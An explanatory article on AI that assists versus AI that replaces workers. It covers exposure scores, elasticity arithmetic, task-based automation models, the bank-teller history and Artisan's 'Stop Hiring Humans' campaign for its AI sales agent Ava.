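# AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them: marketing claims and effects on employment

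## What it means for AI to assist or replace a worker

Some companies that sell artificial intelligence for the workplace say it will help employees do their jobs faster or better. Others say it will do the job itself, so that the buyer can employ fewer people. Researchers and policymakers have argued for years over which claim describes AI's effect on employment, and much of the disagreement arises because "assist" and "replace" can each mean several different things.

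The same AI product can assist workers, take over much of their work and reduce the number of people employed. For example, a seller might advertise an assistant for customer-support staff that shows them the customer's history and suggests an answer, leaving them free to deal with the person. Within a few weeks, the staff might be letting it draft most of their replies and only glancing at each draft before sending it. The employer might then notice that everyone gets through more enquiries in a day and stop filling posts when people leave, so that a year later fewer people have the job.

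What sellers claim about a product, how staff use it, and whether employers end up wanting more or fewer of these workers are separate questions. A seller or employer makes an augmentation claim by stating that a product helps workers without taking their place, and a replacement claim by stating that it does the work of people whom the buyer then need not hire or keep. Staff may use the product in a way that matches neither claim. In automating use, a person hands over a task and takes the result with little involvement, as the support staff do with their drafts. In augmenting use, the person works on the task with the system, by revising, learning or checking. Demand for labour depends on the employer's decisions, which show up in payrolls and job advertisements but hardly at all in sales brochures.

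Software that is sold to replace workers, or that does some of their tasks alone, may also fail to reduce employment. A seller might promise a finance director that its software will replace half the support team, but the buyer might keep the whole team because staff have to correct every second reply. Or a company might let the software answer every parcel query alone, a purely automating use, and hire more people for the complaints that it cannot handle.

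### Tasks, occupations and exposure

Economists who study automation start from the task. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) treats tasks as the building blocks of work, though it acknowledges that they can be defined broadly or narrowly. An occupation is a bundle of tasks that employers usually give to one person. The standard American inventory is O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations through nearly 20,000 task statements. A support worker's tasks might be reading the enquiry, looking up the account, deciding on a refund, writing the reply, calming an angry customer and recording the case. Software that drafts replies takes over one of these tasks and leaves others, such as calming the customer, to the worker.

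Which tasks a technology automates can matter more than how many. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of Hollywood screenwriters, who welcomed word processors but resisted AI, to the point of a long strike in 2023. Both technologies automate part of writing a script, but word processors only saved typing time, while AI could replace the storytelling skill that studios pay for. A similar distinction could apply to the support assistant. If it only types up what an experienced employee already knows about the product, the employee's knowledge is still needed, but if it supplies that knowledge, any polite person could do the job without the experience.

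That second kind of help can hurt workers even if nobody loses a job. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that guides untrained people through aircraft maintenance using a camera on a hard hat. The tool would assist these workers, but it would also replace the certified expertise that airlines used to pay for. Airlines might hire more technicians than before, since each would get more done, and pay would still fall.

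Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is already used to do. The most cited scores come from a team led by researchers at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which rated the O*NET tasks in 2023. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. A task counted as exposed if a tool built on a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, would cut the time it takes by at least half without lowering quality. Human raters and a language model graded the tasks, and the team added up the grades by occupation. By this measure, about 80% of US workers have at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% have half or more.

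These large numbers are not forecasts of lost jobs, though readers easily take them for that. The rating did not distinguish between a tool that helps with a task and one that takes it away from the worker. If four of the six support tasks above are exposed, the occupation scores two thirds, whether a company doubles its support team or closes it.

The scores have weaknesses even as a measure of what AI can do. They reflect what one model, GPT-4, could do in early 2023. Lund and colleagues describe a replication by Yin and colleagues, who applied the same rules with three newer models and got average exposure levels that differed by a factor of 3.6. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Lund and colleagues connect these differences with what a list of tasks leaves out: knowledge that people cannot put into words, relationships with customers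 and colleagues, and the way one piece of work leads into the next. The OpenAI team had already warned that its analysis would largely fail if occupations do not really break down into tasks. That seems too harsh for a job like support, where much of the day consists of separate enquiries, but it is a more serious concern for a head teacher's job.

### Complements and substitutes

AI is a complement to a group of workers if demand for their labour rises when AI gets cheaper or better, and a substitute if demand falls. Both terms describe the effect on demand for labour, not what the software does.

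Suppose 100 support staff each answer 40 enquiries a day, 4,000 in all, and an AI assistant raises this to 50 each. The same 4,000 enquiries now need 80 people. If two people leave every month and the employer replaces none of them, the team shrinks to 80 in ten months without any dismissals. The software is a partial substitute for workers. It does some of their tasks, so the same output needs fewer hours, but it automates no whole job, and a person still handles every enquiry.

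But the output may not stay the same. If cheaper support lets the company take on more customers and enquiries rise to 6,000 a day, it needs 120 staff. Above 5,000 a day, it needs more staff than before. So a partial substitute can turn out to be a complement if demand grows enough once the service costs less to provide. Someone who watched only the staff at work could not tell which had happened. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study of US payroll records, also note in a footnote that higher productivity in an occupation can lead to more employment in it or less.

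The definitions refer to "a group of workers" because the same tool can affect workers differently, so a claim that AI complements "workers" is incomplete unless it specifies which ones. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a second hypothetical tool for aircraft technicians, one that suggests tests and repairs to trained people and extends what they can do. Junior technicians gain most because they can take on work that used to go to their seniors, who may then face new competition. In a support team, beginners could lose out and veterans gain if the assistant covers everything a beginner learns in the first year but nothing a veteran has learned in ten. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest a mechanism of this sort, in which AI substitutes for written knowledge and makes knowledge gained through experience more valuable.

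### What "augmenting" means

The word "augment" causes the most trouble, partly because it carries an old and attractive ideal. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) pictured a partnership in which people set the goals and judge the results while computers do the routine work. He contrasted this with automated systems whose remaining operators "are there more to help than to be helped". In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach, understand and solve complex problems. His example was an architect working at a screen with a computer that Engelbart called the architect's "clerk".

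An advertisement that uses the word today evokes that picture and adds a promise about jobs. The promise is odd coming from a software company, since the buyer decides how many people to employ.

In growth theory, "augmenting" labour has a formal meaning that does not imply workers benefit. Economists write output as Y = F(K, A × L), where K is machinery and other capital, L is hours of labour and A is a number that multiplies those hours. Technical change is labour-augmenting when it raises A, which has the same effect on output as adding hours of labour. If A rises from 1 to 1.25, 80 support staff supply as much effective labour as 100 did before, as in the example above. Acemoglu and colleagues use the term more loosely, for technology that makes workers more effective at the tasks they already do, such as an electric cable stripper that replaces an electrician's hand tool. They class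 its effect on workers as ambiguous, because the price of the work may fall as electricians get faster.

Other economists define the term differently. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), which models economic growth with AI and an ageing population, calls AI "labor-augmenting" when a larger stock of it raises demand for labour and "labor-replacing" when a larger stock lowers demand. AI becomes labor-replacing when the elasticity of substitution (a measure of how readily AI can stand in for labour) exceeds 1/α, where α is the weight of ordinary capital in production. If α is one third, the threshold is 3. In this model, augmenting AI raises labour demand by definition, while Acemoglu and colleagues leave open whether it does. Economists using the two definitions could therefore agree on all the facts about the support assistant and still disagree about whether it augments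 labour.

The *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), which rates tasks country by country, uses "augmentation" in a sense further from everyday speech. Its rules allow an "augmentation path" only where technology assists the worker in a way that reduces human labour on a substantial part of the task, so what it calls augmentation is partial substitution. Light assistance and general productivity gains do not count.

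In usage studies, the word has another meaning, a style of interaction. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sorts samples of users' conversations by how the person and the model divide the work. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) lists five patterns under two headings. The examples here show what each might look like at the support desk.

| Pattern | What a support worker might do | Anthropic's heading |
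|---|---|---|
| Directive | Ask for a reply to an enquiry and send it | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Ask for a reply, report that the refund link fails, take the corrected version | Automation |
| Task iteration | Work through a difficult letter with the model, draft by draft | Augmentation |
| Learning | Ask how the refund rules work | Augmentation |
| Validation | Write the reply and ask the model to check it | Augmentation |

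Using this scheme, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) classed 57% of usage as augmentation and 43% as automation in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*. They acknowledged that conversation records cannot show what people do with the answers afterwards, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on employment. For example, a support worker who asks Claude about the refund rules is learning, which counts as augmentation, but if the whole team does it, the employer may decide it no longer needs the supervisor who used to explain the rules.

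The line between automation and augmentation also depends on how researchers classify interactions. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026), an analysis of 3,364 interaction patterns from Anthropic's data, counts feedback loops as augmentation and reports an augmentation share of 78.7%. Feedback loops make up 32.5% of the total. Anthropic classifies them as automation, and doing the same here would reduce the augmentation share to 46.2%. The paper uses the higher figure as evidence against the idea of AI as a "job killer", but the figure can't support that claim under either classification, since neither counts jobs. Journalists make the same mistake. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) presented a 52% augmentation share, measured across conversations, as a sign that AI was mostly helping people with their jobs instead of putting them out of work.

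Brynjolfsson and colleagues use Anthropic's classification to separate occupations where AI mainly takes over tasks from those where people mainly work with it. Earlier versions of their paper kept Anthropic's word "augmentative" for the second group, but the August 2026 version uses "complementary usage". They changed the term because labour-augmenting technical change already has a formal meaning in growth theory, and "complementary" directly describes the economic relationship they want to examine.

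The change removes the clash with growth theory, but the new term describes the style of a conversation, not its effect on employment. A conversation in which a support worker asks Claude to check a draft now counts as "complementary" whether or not the employer goes on to hire more support workers, which can only be determined from employment records.

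## How a faster worker can lead to more jobs or fewer

An AI assistant that speeds up a support team can lead to a smaller or larger team, depending on how much sales grow. Sales must grow by more than a little for the team to get larger.

### The arithmetic

Suppose AI takes over a share a of the hours in a task, and checking and correcting its work adds back a share r of the original hours. One unit of output then takes 1 − a + r of the hours it took before, and employment equals output times hours per unit. If a = 0.4 and r = 0.1, each unit takes 0.7 of the old hours, so the employer keeps all its staff only if output rises by 43% (1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43). If checking and correcting take as many hours as the AI saves, employment doesn't change unless output does.

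Sales depend partly on how the saving affects the price. Suppose a company answers support enquiries for other businesses and charges by the case. Its 100 staff handle 4,000 cases a day, and their pay makes up 70% of the price of a case. An AI assistant with the values above cuts the labour cost of a case by 30%, which is 21% of the price. Assume for now that the company passes the full saving on to its customers, wages stay the same and the assistant is free. The price then falls to 79% of its old level.

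The resulting increase in sales depends on the demand elasticity, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity ε is the same at every price, sales are multiplied by 0.79^(−ε). With an elasticity of 0.5, the company sells about 4,500 cases a day and needs 79 people. With an elasticity of 1 it sells about 5,060 cases and needs 89 people, and with an elasticity of 2 it sells about 6,410 and needs 112.

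With an elasticity of 1, customers spend exactly as much on support as before, but 11 jobs are lost because a smaller share of that spending goes to workers' pay. Pay used to account for 70 cents of each dollar customers spent, and now accounts for 49 cents of every 79, or 62%.

If hours per unit fall by a small fraction g, and labour's share of the price is s, the price falls by s × g and sales rise by ε × s × g, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. Employment therefore changes by g × (ε × s − 1), and rises only if ε × s is greater than one. With s at 0.7, the elasticity has to exceed 1.43. For a 30% saving, the exact break-even is higher, about 1.5 (ln 0.7 ÷ ln 0.79), because labour's share of the price falls from 70% to 62% along the way, so each further percentage cut in hours lowers the price by less.

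Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, derives an easier test. He assumes that competition drives the price down to p = w/A, where w is the wage and A is output per worker. Labour's share of the price, s, is then one, and employment grows whenever the elasticity of demand exceeds one. Few services have labour as their only cost. A business that spends only 30% of its price on labour would need an elasticity above 3.3 for employment to grow, because even a large saving in hours lowers the price only slightly.

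The company may also keep some of the saving. The table repeats the example with different amounts passed on to customers.

| Share of the saving passed on | Fall in price | Staff if elasticity is 0.5 | Staff if elasticity is 1 | Staff if elasticity is 2 | Break-even elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 21% | 79 | 89 | 112 | 1.5 |
| Half | 10.5% | 74 | 78 | 87 | 3.2 |
| None | 0% | 70 | 70 | 70 | none |

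If the company keeps all the savings instead of cutting its price, customers have no reason to buy more support, and 30 jobs are lost whatever the elasticity. The owners will spend or invest the extra profit, but probably not on support staff. Paying for the AI also reduces the number of jobs. If the assistant costs 5% of the old price of a case, the price falls by 16% instead of 21%, and an elasticity of 2 gives 99 jobs, compared with 112 if the software is free.

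A 30% cut in hours per case is a generous assumption. It equals a 43% gain in output per hour, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review in which most measured gains in real workplaces were 15–30%. Smaller gains change employment less in either direction and hardly alter the break-even point.

Economists agree on all of this. Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost—and Those It May Disrupt* (2026) sorts occupations by whether AI is more likely to replace or augment workers, and its economist Elsie Peng describes the employment effect as ambiguous even for augmentation, for the same reason. Economists disagree about the elasticity.

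### How far demand can grow

Nobody knows in advance how elastic demand for a new service will be, but Bessen's history of manufacturing gives some idea of how elasticity behaves. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, while consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. This implies that the industry needed about three times as much labour, even though each yard took far less. In the twentieth century the industry shed workers as productivity kept rising. Mills weaving broad cloth employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. Steel employment fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. Bessen attributes some of this decline to trade, but most of it to technology and changing demand.

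His explanation is that people value some uses of cloth more than others. They will buy a first set of clothes at almost any price, but curtains only when cloth is cheap. While cloth is expensive, a price cut makes many new uses worthwhile, so the elasticity of demand is above one. Once most people own the clothes and curtains they want, further price cuts increase sales only slightly. Employment therefore rises and then falls as productivity improves, even if the kind of machine stays the same.

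For a support desk, this suggests asking how many people want help but don't get it. Shorter queues might attract customers who now give up, and small firms with no support line might buy one. But few people would call a parcel company more often because their calls had become cheaper to answer. An elasticity below one seems a reasonable guess.

Most support teams belong to a company that sells something else, so demand for their work depends on the price of that product. Suppose support makes up 5% of the price. A 21% fall in the cost of support then lowers the price by about 1%, and even with an elasticity of 2 the company sells only 2% more. Its support team shrinks from 100 to 71 unless managers decide to offer customers more help. The same assistant could therefore add jobs at an outsourcing company and cut them on an in-house team.

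The elasticity also differs between one company and its whole industry. A support company that cuts its price before its competitors do can take their customers, so it might see an elasticity of 2 or more and hire more people. Once every company has the assistant, extra cases can only come from customers buying more support overall. If the industry's elasticity is 0.5, each company that had 100 people ends up with 79.

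*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models this contest. Firms divide the total spending in their sector in proportion to how much each produces, and each expects to gain market share by automating further than its rivals. In equilibrium they all expand equally and the gains cancel, which the paper calls a "Red Queen effect". Total spending depends on workers' incomes, so each firm's layoffs also reduce its rivals' sales. The result relies on the assumption that a lower price never draws new spending into the sector (a price elasticity of demand of one), which would have been wrong for nineteenth-century cotton.

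Restrepo (2023) reports in *Automation*, a review of the research, that firms adopting automation technology tend to gain sales and employees relative to their competitors. He adds that these gains are to be expected and do not show how automation affects employment overall. A company may therefore be right that its own headcount grew after it adopted AI, even as rivals in its industry lay people off.

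### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Bessen treats technology as labour-augmenting, arguing that machines seldom take over a whole job. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Modeling Automation*, object that this ignores how automation lets machines take over particular tasks. They instead put all the tasks needed for production in order, with machines doing those up to a point I. Automation raises I, and workers lose the tasks between the old point and the new one.

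The simplest version of their model has the formula

Y = B × (K / I)^I × (L / (1 − I))^(1 − I),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and B depends on how productive each is at its tasks. Workers do the fraction 1 − I of the tasks and receive the same fraction of all income. Suppose they do 70% of the tasks, and software takes over a tenth of those. Workers' share of income drops from 70% to 63%. This is the displacement effect. Because firms use software where it is cheaper, total output rises, and that is the productivity effect. With the number of workers fixed, the wage goes up only if output rises by more than 11%, since 0.70 ÷ 0.63 = 1.11.

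Whether output rises by that much depends on how much cheaper the software is. Suppose answering a parcel query costs a dollar in wages. Software that does it for 95 cents takes as much work from staff as software that does it for 10 cents, but it saves 5 cents per query instead of 90. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the technologies most dangerous to workers are the ones they call "so-so", which are just good enough for firms to adopt and not much cheaper than the people they replace. In the support company example above, the price of the assistant similarly used up part of the saving.

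Acemoglu and Restrepo also give an example in which machines and workers are equally productive at every task. Displacement outweighs the productivity gain, and wages fall, whenever the economy's capital is worth between 2 and 6.5 years of output. The American figure is about 3, so the example shows that wages can fall under ordinary-looking conditions. However, Acemoglu and Restrepo chose the productivity figures for illustration rather than estimating them.

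Two other kinds of progress help workers in the model. The first is better software for tasks that are already automated. If software answers all the parcel queries today, a better version takes no further work from staff and only lowers costs, so demand for labour rises. The second is the creation of new tasks that people do better than machines, such as writing and testing the help articles that support software draws on. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call this the reinstatement effect, and in their model it always raises demand for labour. Using American industry data, they attribute the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks may also pay better. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* reports a wage premium for people doing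 them, because the expertise involved is scarce.

In the model, new tasks may not arrive at the same time as automation, and the people who lost the old tasks may not be able to do the new ones. For example, a company may automate a support worker's parcel queries and hire someone else to test help articles.

### When making workers more effective lowers their pay

Labour-augmenting technical change can hurt workers too, under a condition that Acemoglu and Restrepo state exactly. In a competitive labour market, the hourly wage equals what the last hour of work adds to output. Technology that makes each worker 1% more effective pushes this up by 1%, because every hour now counts for more. It also makes effective labour more plentiful compared with machines, which lowers the value of each effective hour by s_K / σ per cent. Here s_K is capital's share of income and σ is the elasticity of substitution,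 this time between capital and labour. With the amounts of capital and labour fixed, the change in the wage is therefore

1 − s_K / σ

per cent. Wages fall if σ is smaller than capital's share.

If a bakery's two ovens already run all day, a tool that lets the bakers shape loaves twice as fast won't help it sell more bread. The bakery will have more bakers than the ovens can use, which tends to push down their pay. The bakers would be better off if extra labor could make up for the shortage of ovens. σ measures how easily labor can substitute for capital in this way. With capital's share of income at 0.35, a tool that makes workers 10% more effective lowers wages by about 4% if σ is 0.25 and raises them by about 5% if σ is 0.7.

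Acemoglu and Restrepo put most estimates of σ between 0.5 and 1 and capital's share between 0.3 and 0.4, so labour-augmenting change should raise wages in the economy as a whole. They see this as a reason not to model automation as labour-augmenting, because their earlier research found that robots reduced local wages and employment. A single workplace can be much more like the bakery. The condition also assumes that firms don't add equipment, such as another oven, so it is more useful for the first few years than for the long run. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the corresponding risk to employment, which arises when labour depends so heavily on other inputs that firms can't expand output.

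This condition can look like the reverse of the one in the previous section, but the two concern different changes. The earlier condition applies to a larger stock of AI, which is "labor-replacing" if it can too easily stand in for workers. This one applies to a tool that makes the workers themselves more effective, which lowers their pay if they can't do much without more equipment.

In *Cheaper AI, More Informality?*, Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti (2026) simulate a 1% fall in the price of imported AI in a typical Latin American economy. Formal employment expands if AI complements workers in formal jobs. If AI substitutes for them, demand for formal workers falls, and people move into informal work without legal protections. Total employment could then look fairly steady while the jobs got worse.

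### Helping the user and replacing the colleague

Most AI tools have users who stay employed, and their experience is a poor guide to the effect on everyone else. In the support company with an elasticity of 0.5, each of the 79 remaining staff handles 57 cases a day, up from 40. They may like the assistant very much, even though 21 of their former colleagues no longer work there because of it.

The effect is stronger when the user and the colleague do different jobs. Suppose each disputed refund takes a junior an hour to collect the records and draft a summary, and a senior another hour to decide the case and write to the customer. Juniors cost $15 an hour and seniors $30, so a case costs $45 in pay. The company then gives seniors a tool that collects the records and writes the summary. The senior handles the case alone, with an extra ten minutes for checking, and the cost falls to $35.

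Demand for senior hours rises by 17% even if the number of cases stays the same, since seniors now do a little of what juniors did. If the company passes on the saving and the demand elasticity is 2, cases rise by 65% and senior hours nearly double. Demand for junior hours on these cases falls to zero at every elasticity. The tool complements the seniors and substitutes for the juniors, so a seller's promise that it would assist senior staff and not replace them would be true.

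The company might still find other work for the juniors. If it stops hiring them, it might also have no one to promote in a few years, because juniors learn to decide refunds by preparing them. The arithmetic above leaves out this problem, and an employer looking at one year's budget might too.

### Expert and inexpert tasks

The support example has so far held the wage fixed, but the tool may change who can do the job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) assume that a worker must do every task in a job that machines don't, and so needs enough skill for the hardest of them. If automation removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average and fewer people can do it well, so pay rises and employment falls. If automation removes the hard tasks, more people qualify, so pay falls and employment rises.

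They illustrate this with two office jobs that computers changed after 1980. Both involved much routine record-keeping, so a measure of exposure would have treated them alike. For accounting clerks, computers mostly took over basic bookkeeping and left the clerks with problems that need training. For inventory clerks, computers took over the more skilled tasks, such as checking stock against specifications and computing prices, and left the clerks with counting, stocking and weighing.

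| | Accounting clerks, 1980 | Accounting clerks, 2018 | Inventory clerks, 1980 | Inventory clerks, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | 0.54 million | 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $18.17 | $14.30 | $12.43 |

To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Autor and Thompson compared the tasks listed for American occupations in 1977 and 2018. They matched descriptions with nearly the same meaning to identify the tasks each occupation had lost and gained. They measured expertise by vocabulary, assuming that expert tasks involve rare words specific to a particular field. Across 303 occupations, losing expert tasks was associated with lower pay and more employment relative to the average, while losing inexpert tasks was associated with higher pay and less employment.

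Apart from the effect of task difficulty, occupations that gained tasks grew and those that lost tasks shrank. Autor and Thompson interpret a change in the number of tasks as a change in employers' demand for the work, and a change in expertise as a change in how many people can do it. Automation usually changes both the number of tasks and the expertise required, so it is hard to predict the number of jobs from expertise alone.

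Accounting clerk jobs may instead have fallen because computers made clerks so productive that businesses had all the bookkeeping they wanted, which would mean the demand elasticity was low. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this explanation in a footnote, but their model excludes it by assuming an elasticity above one. The 39% rise in pay fits scarce expertise better, because satisfied demand alone would not raise pay. But average pay can also rise when lower-paid clerks leave, so the figure doesn't show that a typical clerk of 1980 ended up better off.

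*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) applies the argument to AI. In customer support, an assistant that resets passwords and tracks parcels leaves staff with the angry customers and complicated cases, so the company needs more skilled staff and has to pay them more. An assistant that supplies a veteran's product knowledge lets the company hire less skilled staff and pay them less, as the previous section described.

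These changes in pay also affect the number of jobs. In the worked example, an elasticity of 1.5 kept employment at about 100. If the assistant also makes the job easier and pay falls by 10%, the price of a case drops further and the company needs about 110 people. If it makes the job harder and pay rises by 10%, the company needs about 91. The first assistant looks better for workers if only jobs are counted, but existing staff might disagree because their pay has been cut.

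### Bank tellers and cash machines

Economists often cite bank tellers as an example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) gives the usual account. Cash machines took over much of tellers' work, and between 1988 and 2004 the number of tellers needed to run an average urban branch in the United States fell from 20 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them to compete for customers, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. The remaining tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them other services.

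Hours per branch fell to 0.65 of their old level, while the number of branches rose to 1.43 times its old level. Multiplying the two gives 0.93, or about 7% fewer urban tellers, so new branches made up for most of the lost work but not all of it. For a slightly different period, 1985 to 2002, econlife (2015) reports that the number of tellers nationwide rose from 500,000 to 527,000 while cash machines increased from 60,000 to 352,000. These figures suggest that teller numbers held roughly steady as cash machines spread.

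It is less clear how much the machines contributed. They did make transactions cheaper, at 27 cents against $1.07 for a teller, according to *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (Oks, 2026). But Oks also quotes the economist David Autor, who notes that the government was loosening the rules on where banks could open branches. Some of the new branches would have opened even without cash machines, so lower costs can't explain all of the 43% increase in branches. Employment in banking as a whole also fell. The Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland's *Where Have All the Tellers Gone?* (1997) reported that it had dropped considerably in ten years, even as the industry grew strongly.

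Tellers did lose their jobs later. Oks counts 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010, 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. He blames the smartphone, because customers who can pay in a cheque by phone have little reason to visit a branch. The number of branches per head has fallen by nearly 30% since 2009. He argues that the financial crisis is an unlikely cause because teller numbers were about the same in 2010 as in 2007. His evidence is mostly timing, and the pandemic also sped up the decline, but it is plausible that fewer visits led to fewer branches and fewer tellers.

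Oks wrote partly to correct the American vice president, J. D. Vance, who had said that there are more tellers now than when the cash machine was created. Whether that is true depends on the starting year and who is counted. The University of Michigan's Ford School puts the number at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 by 2010. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* lists 339,200 jobs in 2025, including part-time ones. By these figures Vance is just about right, but the occupation has lost over 40% of its jobs since 2010.

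Cash machines reduced the labour each branch needed, but customers still wanted branches, so the lower cost could lead banks to open more. Phones reduced the demand for branches at any price. The worked example of the support company assumes that only price affects demand, so it would miss a change like this. A support company might keep all its clients and still lose half its cases because people had begun asking the AI on their phones how to reset the router.

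The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects teller jobs to fall by another 13% by 2035, to 294,500, partly because of online banking and newer machines. Video kiosks let one teller serve customers at several branches, and "enhanced" cash machines issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, leaving tellers with more complicated requests. The bureau expects these machines to make tellers more productive and reduce demand for their work. Cash machines also made tellers more productive in the 1990s, but banks were opening branches then and are closing them now.

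## How companies describe AI products to workers, buyers and investors

Companies that sell AI cannot predict how it will affect their customers' staffing, just as the makers of cash machines could not. They still make claims about staffing, sometimes directly and sometimes by implication, with words such as "copilot" or "employee".

### Copilots, teammates and AI employees

Artisan, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023, has used nearly all of these words for one product, Ava. The software does part of the job of a business development representative (BDR), a junior salesperson who finds possible customers, emails and phones them uninvited, and books meetings for the account executives who close sales.

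"Copilot" and "assistant" suggest that a person is in charge. Jaspar Carmichael-Jack (2026), Artisan's chief executive, describes his competitors this way in *Artisan launches Ava 2.0, the autonomous AI BDR built for enterprise*, where he writes that most AI sales tools are copilots, which "assist with individual tasks but still need a human driving". A seller who uses either word implies that somebody keeps the job and does it faster or better with the software, but doesn't specify how many such people the buyer will need. For example, the support company in the previous section could give a copilot to all 79 of its remaining staff.

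"Teammate" and "coworker" suggest software that completes whole pieces of work. Artisan's *Business Development Representative* (2026), a job advertisement, calls the company's product Ava "a teammate" and denies that it is "a tool someone uses". A team of five that adds a software teammate may stay at five people or shrink to four, and the description would be accurate either way, which probably explains some of the word's appeal.

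Sellers who use the terms "AI employee" and "digital labor" promise much more. Artisan used both terms when it announced a funding round in 2024, and said that its software, Ava, automated 80% of a business development representative's role. It also described five levels of autonomy. At level 1 a person reviews the software's work, at level 2 the software writes and sends emails by itself, and at level 5 it outperforms people at every skill the role requires. A year later, Carmichael-Jack wrote in *Artisan raises $25M series A* (2025) that the company built its AI employees to "fully take over specific jobs".

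A buyer can use its payroll to check a claim that software does 80% of a business development representative's (BDR's) work. If the claim is true, the same amount of outreach needs a fifth of the staff, and a company that wants to keep all its BDRs busy has to do five times as much outreach.

| Wording | What the seller commits to | What would count against it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
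| Copilot, assistant | A person does the job faster or better with the software | Users are no faster and their work is no better | How many users the buyer needs |
| Teammate, coworker | The software completes work that people hand to it | People have to redo the work | Whether it joins the team or takes someone's place |
| AI employee, digital labour | The software does a job that the buyer would otherwise pay a person to do | The buyer still needs people for that job | Whether the buyer dismisses staff, hires fewer, or does work that nobody did before |

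Large companies also adopted this vocabulary. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of the software company Salesforce, told the 2025 Davos meeting that today's chief executives would be the last to manage only humans. Mentions of terms such as "AI agents", "AI workforce" and "digital labor" on earnings calls rose by 779% in a year, according to Axios' *AI terms skyrocket in company earnings calls*. The figure, from the document-search company AlphaSense, combines terms that imply replacement with terms that don't, and without the starting number readers can't tell how common they had become.

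### The "Stop Hiring Humans" campaign

Artisan first advertised its software as a way to help workers. Its early slogans included "Be more productive" and "Upskill with AI", and few people noticed them, according to IBTimes UK's *'Stop Hiring Humans' Billboards Spread Across US Cities*. In October 2024 the company began putting up billboards in San Francisco that read "Stop Hiring Humans". Others promised that Artisans, as it calls its AI employees, "won't complain about work-life balance". PetaPixel's *Billboards Around San Francisco Urge You to ‘Stop Hiring Humans’* (2024) reported that the company advertised its sales agent as working with "no human input" and costing 96% less than a person in the same job.

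The campaign later spread to New York, including Times Square. Carmichael-Jack told a reporter that the people who saw the billboards from the street mattered less than those who photographed and shared them. He said he received thousands of death threats. US Senator Bernie Sanders asked on X how displaced workers would survive without jobs or income.

Within weeks of the launch, Carmichael-Jack told the *San Francisco Chronicle*, "I actually don't think people should stop hiring humans," as Landymore reports in *Humans Alarmed at AI Company's "Stop Hiring Humans" Billboards*. He later said that the billboards were "mostly just for attention". Artisan had 35 employees at the time and was recruiting 22 more, some of them for sales. In AIM Research's *$25 Million Says You Shouldn't Hire Humans*, he nevertheless predicts that the slogan will have "more merit" in the long run, as AI takes over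 more work.

Artisan's "stop hiring humans" billboard campaign seems to have worked as advertising. Carmichael-Jack (2026), in *Why we put "stop hiring humans" on billboards*, says it cost $2 million and brought in millions of dollars in annual recurring revenue. Milder campaigns that Artisan ran in between did less well, according to SaaStr, an Artisan customer that runs conferences for software companies.

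Ava does less than the billboards implied. It researches prospects, writes to them, answers their replies and books meetings, but people make the cold calls. In his essay on the billboards, Carmichael-Jack argues that a human voice can build a connection with a stranger, and that AI is not good at this and probably shouldn't be. He gave more practical reasons at a SaaStr conference in 2026, saying that the law forbids AI cold calls and that people are still better at them, though he expected AI voices to catch up in a couple of years. SaaStr describes his longer-term goal as removing the user from the workflow entirely.

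The software has meanwhile taken over other parts of the work. With the first version of Ava, a person reviewed every reply and booked every meeting. Ava 2.0, which Artisan launched in May 2026, can do both without a person. By October 2026, the company was also selling an AI account executive that gives product demonstrations and handles objections, according to *Artisan*, a profile by Y Combinator, a start-up investor that backs the company. In May, Carmichael-Jack had said that Ava would free account executives to do more selling.

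Artisan retired the slogan in August 2026 and announced that it was hiring its first human business development representative (BDR). The job pays $60,000 to $80,000 a year including commission. Artisan warned applicants in the advertisement, "You're not joining a BDR team. You are the BDR team." Carmichael-Jack expects the new hire, working with Ava, to outperform most companies' entire BDR teams.

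He cites the new hire as proof that people and AI belong together. But if one person using Ava can outperform a whole team, a company that doesn't want more outreach can do without the rest of the team.

### Whether customers' sales teams grow

Carmichael-Jack goes further and makes an augmentation claim about employment. He writes that in every deployment he has watched, the customer had more people in its go-to-market team (everyone who sells or markets its products) a year later, and that customers don't fire their business development representatives and replace them with Ava. The only staff number he gives is that the largest customer uses Ava alongside more than 1,000 human reps, which can't show growth because it is a headcount at a single moment.

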